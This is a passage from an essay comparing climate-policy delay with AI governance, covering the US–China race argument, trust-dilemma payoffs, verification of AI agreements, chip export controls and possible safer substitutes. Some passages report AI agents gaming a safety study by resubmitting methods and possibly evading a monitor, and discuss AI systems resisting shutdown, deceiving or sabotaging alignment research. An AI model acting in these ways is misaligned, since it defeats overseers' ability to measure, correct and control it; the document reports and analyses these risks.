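The argument about power had shaped energy policy earlier, after Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States in 1973 and the Iranian revolution raised prices again in 1979. Presidents and Congress began to treat domestic fuel as part of national defence. A 1978 law barred most new power stations from burning oil or natural gas, which pushed utilities towards coal, the fuel that emits the most carbon dioxide. A 1980 law created a public corporation to support production of liquid fuel from coal and shale, though it also provided for a National Academy of Sciences study of the effects of the extra carbon dioxide.

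Fear of relying on imported oil also led to policies that cut emissions. The United States set its first fuel economy standards for cars in a 1975 law, and France began a nuclear programme that within about 15 years supplied roughly three-quarters of its electricity. Security policy favoured energy that a country could produce itself, so the effect on the climate depended on the energy source.

### Free riding or domestic conflict

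Nordhaus stresses free riding on other countries' emissions cuts as an explanation for climate policy delay, and this resembles the race argument. If free riding explained the delay, one would expect governments to do more when others did more, and to do almost nothing without a treaty that detected cheating. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) examined statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers and found little evidence of either pattern in many of the most important cases, so they blame conflict within countries instead.

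Byrd-Hagel fits their account quite well. West Virginia would have wanted to sell coal whatever China did. The Paris Agreement later met much of the Senate's complaint, because China and nearly every other country made a pledge under it. Most Republican leaders still opposed it, and Trump has taken the United States out of it twice. Many senators probably used China's exemption to argue for a position they already held.

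The theory of free riding is harder to refute than this suggests. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) single out the two predictions in *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, and neither follows strictly from the theory. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide, $15 of it in one country. A selfish government there would still make every cut that cost less than $15 a tonne, with no treaty and regardless of what other countries did. Modest, uncoordinated policies, which most countries had for decades, are therefore consistent with both free riding and domestic conflict.

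Small countries provide a better test of the free-riding explanation, since almost none of the damage from their emissions falls on them. Finland's first carbon tax, at about one euro a tonne, was not far above what national self-interest would have justified. But Sweden, whose economy is also well under 1 percent of the world's, began in 1991 at about 25 euros a tonne for households, a rate that Swedish politics can explain but free riding can't.

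Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries for *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*. Unconditional pledges by one government raised support for ambitious policy in other countries, but pledges to act once others do, which is roughly what the Senate was asking for, did not.

### The race argument in Washington

American officials began to fear losing an AI race in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Since January 2025, officials have given the race as a main reason for having few rules on AI. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who thought the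 model proved that the revoked order had held American firms back "without asking whether China would do the same".

At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and the United States, like Britain, declined to sign the closing declaration. He was mostly complaining about European rules for American companies. In a remark quoted by Lawfare, Vance has also used the race argument directly against a pause, which he fears could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that May on "Winning the AI Race", and the White House's AI plan in July opened by declaring a race for global dominance.

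*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which officials and companies use the language of national security to weaken rules at home and reduce international agreements to statements of principle. Companies had used this language for years, for instance against California's SB 1047. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further than any of them when he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, writing, according to Lawfare, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, so Hegseth was accepting a danger that most of the warnings are about.

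In September 2026, after Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down, Trump answered that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was leading China and everyone else (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). His slogan is a claim about power, and it would be a reason to build the technology even if China stopped.

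The race argument has not always succeeded. Supporters of the 2025 freeze on state AI laws warned that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate removed the freeze almost unanimously. California, New York and Illinois then passed their laws. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he mainly gave reasons unrelated to China. The argument seems to have the most influence in the White House and in diplomacy, where state legislatures cannot get around it. Its effect on Congress is hard to separate from that of the dispute over preemption, which would have held up a federal law anyway.

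### Whether China is racing

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that China is largely absent from the race. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that the idea of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same case and concludes that the race to human-level AI is mainly between American companies.

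Transformer reports that the Chinese government's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention general AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards general AI. Transformer also reports that Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a state-led attempt would require, and that Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

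Some of the people who tell the story gain from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China. He then started a fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. A co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's wrote the Transformer article, so it is not independent support for him. To its credit, the article discloses that the newsletter's main funder also paid for two of the research groups that shaped American policy on China.

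The evidence has limits. Low spending may reflect a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls helped to cause, more than a lack of ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build general AI. A government with a secret programme would not put it in a five-year plan. Above all, what China does now is poor evidence of what it would do if the United States stopped and gave it a chance to take the lead.

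Still, a false belief about a rival can be harmful. In 1960 John Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Satellite photographs showed the following year that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States greatly expanded its own force anyway. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 AI conference in Shanghai complained that the first line of Trump's plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

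### A two-country example

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Each number in the table is what a country gets if it makes the choice on the left.

| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises to hold back don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

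Now suppose racing also risks disaster, such as losing control of the system or provoking an attack by a frightened rival. The risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, and of racing together from 2 to 1.5.

| | Other country holds back | Other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 2 | 1.5 |

Each country now does best to hold back if the other does, but it should still race if the other races. Both could end up holding back or both racing, depending on what each expects the other to do. If p is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and racing is worth 2p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 + 0.5p. Holding back is therefore better if p is greater than one-third.

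Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence is this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other country did.) With the payoffs as listed here, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

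The conclusion depends on two assumptions. One is that a country that holds back avoids the disaster, but a system that escaped human control would be unlikely to stay within one country's borders. If the country that holds back alone gets 0.5 instead of 1 in the second table, holding back is the better choice only when the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

The other assumption is that the risk is large. If a disaster counts as zero and r is the chance that a lone racer causes one, racing alone is worth 4(1 − r), which is less than 3 only if r is more than 25 percent. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 5 percent. A government that accepted this estimate would hold back only if it counted a disaster as worse than −16, on a scale where the gain from mutual restraint over mutual racing is 1. The choice between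 the two tables therefore depends on how likely and how bad people think a catastrophe is, and experts disagree about both.

Katzke and Futerman answer that people who make the strongest form of the race argument can't call the danger small, because if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed state, losing control of it would threaten its makers just as much. They add that a rival who believed in such a weapon might attack before it was finished, and that whoever controlled it could overpower their own country's democracy. In one of their examples, which goes against restraint, a government would go ahead because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds the system and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise.

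Their reply works well against Aschenbrenner, who expects a decisive weapon. It works less well against the Trump administration, because several of its advisers don't expect one. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent general AI "a distraction". For officials who define winning as the world buying American technology, AI is an ordinary export industry with ordinary risks, and the first table describes it better. But then losing the race would be an ordinary commercial loss, which is a much weaker reason to refuse safety rules.

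### Inspecting a model

Governments can trust each other's promises more easily if they can check them. They can check a coal power station fairly well, because it is large, it stays in one place, and its owner has to buy coal. Even so, checking emissions was one of the most bitterly disputed subjects at the 2009 climate summit in Copenhagen, where China resisted outside scrutiny.

Katzke and Futerman use the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. An inspector has to see enough to be sure that the other side is complying, but not so much that the inspection exposes the other side's defences. This is easiest when the weapon looks different from civilian equipment and the rest of the economy doesn't use it. Katzke and Futerman admit that general-purpose AI meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because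 it would need the world's largest data centres, which satellites can see and whistleblowers can report on.

That argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. The companies that warn about superintelligence expect to reach it by improving the models they already sell, in the same data centres that serve their customers. Satellite images can show how many buildings there are, but not what the chips inside are doing. The finished model is also easy to hide, because a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

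Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful. They point out that AI can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. In the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build dangerous systems on widely available hardware. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that this would make control harder, as would training spread over many sites. Their best remaining argument is that the threshold is low. If a one-in-three or one-in-nine chance of compliance is enough, inspectors who can watch only the chips might still be worth having.

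Chips are the easiest part of an AI agreement to monitor because very few companies make the most advanced ones. An agreement would also need some access to the AI companies, like METR had at Anthropic. It is hard to imagine either government giving the other's inspectors that access.

### Governments as customers

Armed forces burn a great deal of fuel, but the carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product. In AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds a hidden flaw in a program can help the software company repair it or a spy agency exploit it. Governments want such models for cyber operations, intelligence analysis and weapons, so the officials who would regulate the most capable systems work for one of the industry's important customers. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

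Climate and AI rules have both included military exemptions. The Kyoto negotiators left emissions from multilateral military operations out of countries' totals, and the European Union's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for defence or national security. The exemption matters more for AI, because a military model could itself escape control.

In early 2026 the US government used its position as a customer against Anthropic, which had refused to let it use the Claude model for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump and Hegseth declared the company a threat to supply chain security on 27 February and banned it from government contracts, along with businesses that use its product. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI quickly offered to provide what Anthropic had refused. Dispatches, which is very hostile to the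 administration, predicts that the government will have to back down because so many of its systems already depend on Claude.

The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and in a democracy elected officials, not a supplier, should normally decide how the armed forces fight. But the usual remedy for a bad contract is to buy elsewhere. If the government punishes the supplier, other developers learn that setting safety limits can lose them far more than one customer. This is the race argument applied to companies, with the government imposing the penalty. Fear of losing Pentagon contracts for being too careful was not a significant reason for oil companies to resist climate rules.

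### Rules that came from security fears

Security fears have also produced some of the strictest AI rules in the United States. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. This was seven months before the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. The officials behind the policy feared that whichever country first built general AI would gain a lasting advantage.

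The Trump administration used the same race to justify loosening the controls. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than on Chinese ones, and in December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to Lau and colleagues. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

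The United States is now tightening its chip controls again. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and large Nvidia customer accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Members of both parties want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips. The Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader of the House both support adding some restrictions, which is more agreement than any bill on model safety has had.

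Export controls affect who has advanced AI but do nothing to make it safer. They might give a careful country time to work on alignment. Aschenbrenner hoped the United States could "cash in" part of a lead this way, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the current administration has shown little interest in doing so. The controls may be more useful as practice for enforcing a treaty. Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, which treaty inspectors would also need to know.

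Other measures deal with the models themselves. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation And Security", which tells officials to assess new models and decide which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Dispatches says a compulsory 30-day period for security analysis follows before release. But the federal reviews that Trump set up are voluntary, so the order probably relies more on pressure than on law. Such pressure kept Anthropic from launching Fable that month.

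Government AI testing bodies have survived by changing their names. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a brief that emphasised threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That autumn the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that described their security weaknesses. Officials who would not fund safety work will apparently fund much the same tests if the subject is security. These tests concentrate on whether models help with weapons and hacking, and may cover bias or job losses less thoroughly.

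Rivalry has not prevented talks with China either. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Transformer notes that at about the same time the Wall Street Journal reported that he would lead possible AI talks with China. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were to meet again by November.

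A channel or a dialogue doesn't bind either government. But talks can help in a trust dilemma in a way they can't in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side wants to hold back if it believes the other will. If one government honestly reported an embarrassing accident, the other would have a reason to raise its estimate of p.

### China's later role in clean energy

China's record on climate suggests that a rival can change. Beijing refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure at Copenhagen, and *Notes from the other existential risk* recalls that many campaigners wrote China off. China now makes over 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than the rest of the world combined. The essay argues that there are early signs of a similar change in AI, such as China's part in international forums and the attention to safety in its revised governance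 framework. It also warns against trusting China without verification. China is still by far the largest emitter, and outside analysts rate its net-zero plans as highly insufficient.

The senators of 1997 were therefore right about the next decade but wrong to treat China's position as fixed. If the United States had cut its own emissions anyway, it would have lost less than they feared and might have owned more of the solar industry. But China built solar panels mainly because it wanted an export industry and less dependence on imported fuel, not to protect the climate or in return for American restraint. As a side effect, cutting emissions became cheaper for everyone. Competition to build more capable AI has no such side effect unless buyers and governments start to prefer safer systems.

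## Missing substitutes

Under this explanation, politicians delayed because they had no affordable substitute for fossil fuels. When James Hansen testified in 1988, a senator who wanted to stop burning coal could offer voters nuclear power, which many feared, or higher electricity bills.

### How clean power became cheap

The best record of the change comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Its report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) compares technologies by levelised cost, roughly the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces.

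| Technology | Cost in 2010 | Cost in 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | about $400 per megawatt hour | $44 | 89% |
| Onshore wind | about $115 per megawatt hour | $33 | 71% |
| Offshore wind | about $210 per megawatt hour | $78 | 63% |
| Large batteries, installed | about $2,600 per kilowatt hour of storage | $140 | about 95% |

The 2010 costs for solar and wind are calculated from the percentages, and the 2010 battery cost comes from PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'*. More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produce power for less than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant could. Gas power has become more expensive, partly because data centres have contributed to a shortage of turbines.

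Solar panels got cheaper mostly because people bought them. The world's solar capacity doubled about six times between 2010 and 2025, so an 89 percent fall in cost works out to about 31 percent per doubling (0.69⁶ ≈ 0.11). Germany paid far above the market price for solar power from 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then expanded so fast that panel prices fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024. The lack of a cheap substitute was therefore partly a result of the delay, since panels would probably have become cheap sooner if governments had bought more of them in the 1980s.

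### Cheap power and slow politics

Political scientists who blame domestic interests for the delay, such as Aklin and Mildenberger, can point out that Congress cut the clean energy credits in 2025 and the EPA repealed its endangerment finding in 2026, when solar and wind were already cheaper than almost anything else a utility could build. Dardour and colleagues find that solar power costs nearly twice as much in the United States and Germany as in China, because of slow permits, queues for grid connections and higher costs for everything except the panels. Offshore wind costs $141 per megawatt hour in the United States and $49 in China. Governments could fix some of these problems without new technology. Investment in clean energy factories has roughly halved since 2023, which the agency attributes to China's attempt to curb its own overproduction and to the American cuts.

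Some governments also acted before the substitutes were cheap. Sweden taxed carbon in 1991, and Britain passed its climate act in 2008, when solar power cost about ten times what it does now.

People who blame missing substitutes have two decent replies. One is that the substitute is still incomplete. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and electricity from a solar plant with enough batteries to be 95 percent reliable costs a little under $85 per megawatt hour at the best sites, compared with about $53 from new gas plants in the United States. Aircraft and cement works have no cheap low-carbon alternative. The other is that a cheap substitute cuts emissions even where politicians do nothing. The world added more than 690 gigawatts of renewable capacity in 2025, a record, and renewables now produce more of its electricity than coal does. Cheap solar power has probably done more to reduce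 climate damage than to shorten the delay in policy.

### Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton cited the lack of a substitute to explain why AI worried him more than climate change. In May 2023 he told Reuters that the remedy for climate change was obvious ("just stop burning carbon") but with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He called a pause in AI development "utterly unrealistic" and told CNN that China wouldn't stop if the United States did. He wanted to continue developing AI and spend comparable resources on making it safe.

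He was comparing a remedy that no country could have adopted overnight with one that he rejected as unrealistic. "Stop training more powerful systems" is as clear an instruction as "stop burning carbon". The difference is that people who stop burning carbon can now get their electricity from other sources. Hopkins (2026), in the political newsletter *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't*, calls climate change a failure of will and AI a failure of knowledge, but this ignores the decades when nobody knew how to make a cheap solar panel.

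Hinton's proposals are now more definite. In November 2026 he told the Guardian that AI could bring a wonderful future, but that people might have been better off never developing it. According to *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a press report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he wants a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to require strong statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before a company can release it. He compares the present approach to selling thalidomide in the 1950s and dealing with the birth defects afterwards.

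Hinton's rule would have governments demand proof of safety, but it doesn't tell engineers how to build a safe system. At a meeting of European leaders in Dublin that month, Hinton was still concerned with how to keep a system's behaviour aligned with human aims as its abilities grow, according to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı* (2026). A drug regulator can demand proof of safety because drug companies sometimes have it. If no developer could supply that proof for a very capable model, Hinton's rule would amount to a ban.

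Developers would adopt a safer substitute for advanced AI only if it required them to give up little capability, money or time.

### Systems limited by design

Some of the benefits people expect from advanced AI have already come from narrow tools. By 2022, AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, had predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and it earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It cannot write an email or break into a company's computers. Narrow tools are mature and pose almost no safety risk in the tasks they do.

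Narrow tools have two weaknesses as a substitute. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and most problems have no comparable data. Narrow tools can also be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described reversing a drug-discovery program that normally steered away from poisonous molecules. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidate toxins, including the nerve agent VX.

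Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" is a more ambitious design, meant to be general without being an agent. Hinton complains of current systems that "their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A system with a goal may form subgoals that nobody intended, such as getting people out of its way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) instead proposes a system with no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data it has seen, and the other would answer questions using those theories, weighted by their probability. The system would report how unsure it was and take no actions itself.

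They suggest that it could help scientists form and test hypotheses, help researchers study how to build safe agents, and act as a guardrail on an agent that someone else has built. The guardrail would estimate the probability that each proposed action causes harm and block any action above a set limit. This last use is not a substitute, because the dangerous agent would still be there.

Scientist AI is far less mature than narrow tools. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build it, with about $30 million. The four largest technology companies together invest more than that in half an hour. Scientist AI remains largely a research programme, and the evidence for it is mostly theoretical.

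Choosing a Scientist AI over an agent would also mean giving up a lot of usefulness, because customers want systems that do things. *The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016* that people would turn tools into agents because agents are more useful, and developers have since done so. Within about three weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023, a programmer had published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted the model for a next step and then carried it out. A user could do the same with a Scientist AI unless its owner controlled access tightly.

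O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the economic system for this preference. As post-growth scholars, they think rich countries should stop pursuing growth for its own sake. They want governments to favour tools that help people over agents that act alone. They are probably right that companies competing on speed and profit won't choose tools unprompted. But their remedy needs a different economic system first, so it would not be a quick substitute.

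### Making the powerful system safe

Most developers prefer to keep the powerful system and remove the danger from it. This resembles carbon capture, in which a power station still burns coal but traps the carbon dioxide before it leaves the chimney. Capture works, but the IPCC estimated in 2005 that a plant with capture would need 10 to 40 percent more energy to produce the same electricity. Capture plants worldwide now trap about 0.1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions from energy.

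Making AI models safer has so far been cheaper than replacing coal. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions in 2022, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train the original model, GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the unmodified GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Making a model do what users want improves the product, so the developer gains more from this safety work than it spends. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe earns nothing from customers, so developers have less reason to pay for it.

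The strongest recent evidence that safety training can be cheap is Anthropic's study of August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked whether AI agents could do the research themselves. They chose ten failures:

- sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking and deception;
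- hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a loophole in the goal) and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model.

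The score is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closes,

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that behaves safely 60 percent of the time before training and 90 percent afterwards has closed 0.3 / 0.4 = 75 percent of the gap to perfect safety. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third gives an average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of only 40 percent. They rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

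According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all held in Petri, an audit that puts a model through simulated conversations.

The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. But each person submitted one design and could not revise it, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck raised the automated score. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and six people averaged 20 percent, but the agents' lead over the best of the six was far smaller. For three of the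 seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved on the untrained model, which suggests it is easy to make a model safer by making it less capable.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65 percent of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to score it, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

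Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks, and that they checked only three kinds of ability for damage. The agents had no goal to work toward when a failure was too new or rare to have a test. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, and an agent that tried harder to cheat might have escaped the monitor. Anthropic's site gives the report a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the narrower title, which includes "Well-characterized", is fairer.

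Three months earlier, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic objection. It argues that even if AI researchers neither sabotage the work nor simply fail at it, they could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research involves vague tasks that people supervise badly. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. A power company can weigh the carbon dioxide it captures, but an AI developer can count only the failures that known tests cover.

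Safety training is therefore mature for ordinary faults but not for loss of control. O'Neill and colleagues go further and describe alignment as a problem with no current solution. That is right if a solution means a guarantee, but the August study shows that developers can reduce several known faults cheaply.

### A slower pace that outsiders can check

In a verified slowdown, developers would build more capable systems more slowly, and outsiders would confirm it. This offers no substitute for those systems. Among climate measures, it most resembles using less energy. In 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, global carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 percent, then mostly rebounded the next year.

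Biology offers a better precedent, a short pause that led to specific rules. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Researchers apparently complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with graded safety rules in February 1975. But nobody had to verify compliance with the moratorium, and few companies had money at stake.

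Verification is the least developed part. Several AI company heads have asked for a slower pace, but the closest thing to a working check is METR's 11-week visit to Anthropic, which the company allowed voluntarily. Checks between rival states would be even harder.

Delaying AI to make it safer also delays its benefits. On the most generous assumption, AI would end all human death on the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion, so a one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the risk at 5 percent, so the delay would have to remove about 15 percent of it. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, so a one-year delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely.

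If AI would instead save a million lives a year, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by only 0.0125 percentage points. Even the superforecaster should then accept the delay if it removed more than about 3 percent of the risk. This calculation counts only people alive today, ignores every harm short of extinction, and assumes that careless developers don't catch up during the delay. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of extra safety research would remove, and the argument for a slowdown depends most on that figure.

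### Hazards people pay for

Solar power was a good substitute for coal because customers were buying electricity, which works the same way when it comes from a solar panel. The carbon dioxide was an unwanted by-product. Whether AI can have a similar substitute depends on whether its hazard is also a by-product.

Developers can remove some hazards without losing anything customers want, because customers don't pay for a chatbot to invent facts, flatter them or leak their personal details. Most of the ten failures in the August study are of this type, which may be one reason the agents could reduce them so cheaply.

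Other hazards come from the ability itself. A model with enough knowledge of virology to help design a vaccine also has knowledge that would help a poisoner, and no amount of training can separate the two completely. A developer can only limit who uses the model and for what. Loss of control is an intermediate case. Customers don't want a system that resists being switched off, but they do want one that works towards a goal for days and gets around obstacles, and an operator who changes their mind is one of those obstacles. Researchers disagree about whether training can remove the resistance and keep the persistence, and this matters more for finding a substitute than anything the August study measured.

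### The small number of developers

Restraint may be possible in AI even without a substitute, because only a handful of companies develop the most capable systems and even fewer supply the chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A government that wanted to limit AI would have to deal with far fewer people and companies than one that wanted to replace every boiler and lorry.

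Counting companies is misleading, though, because greenhouse gas emissions also trace back to few producers. Richard Heede traced 63 percent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions between 1751 and 2010 to just 90 producers of fossil fuels and cement. Closing them would have left billions of people without heat or transport. If governments stopped the training of more powerful AI systems, people could keep using the ones they have. They would lose only future benefits, which voters usually mind less than losing something they already have. This seems a stronger reason to think restraint is possible than the small number of companies.

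The number of developers may also not stay small. The British research organisation GovAI, quoted in *Notes from the other existential risk*, warns that controlling which systems companies build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors estimated a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1 million in five years (2.5⁵ ≈ 98), even if chip prices did not fall. The most capable systems might still come from a few companies, but many more people could build something equal to today's.

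### Adapting without a substitute

People can also reduce the harm from a hazard that they have failed to prevent. In Bangladesh, the Bhola cyclone of 1970 killed at least 300,000 people. When Cyclone Amphan struck in 2020, the authorities moved more than two million people to shelter, and about 130 died in Bangladesh and India together. Better warnings and shelters saved lives without any cut in emissions. Al Gore, like many climate campaigners, once rejected this kind of adaptation. He wrote in 1992 that faith in it was "a kind of laziness", but he had changed his mind by 2008.

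The GovAI passage comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, which separates measures that change what AI systems can do, or who has them, from measures that reduce the harm a given system causes. The second group can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If criminals used AI to attack hospitals, for example, the police could deter them, the hospitals could repair their software, and backups could limit the damage. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of assessing the risks, developing responses and putting them into practice. Adaptation doesn't restrict beneficial uses, so it places almost no safety burden on developers.

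In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI policy should centre on resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to adjust. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer measures that help whatever AI turns out to do, such as incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences where attacks occur. Most protection against fraudulent emails comes from mail filters and browsers, which would work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

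Their argument contradicts the hope that having only a few developers will make AI easier to control. It assumes that AI spreads slowly and that people can recover from its failures. Hinton expects the second assumption to be tested. He told the Guardian that an AI "Chernobyl" would come this year or next, perhaps an attack that cut off electricity or closed the financial system for a week, and that society could get over it. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within six hours. Recovery would have taken longer if the grid had lacked manual controls.

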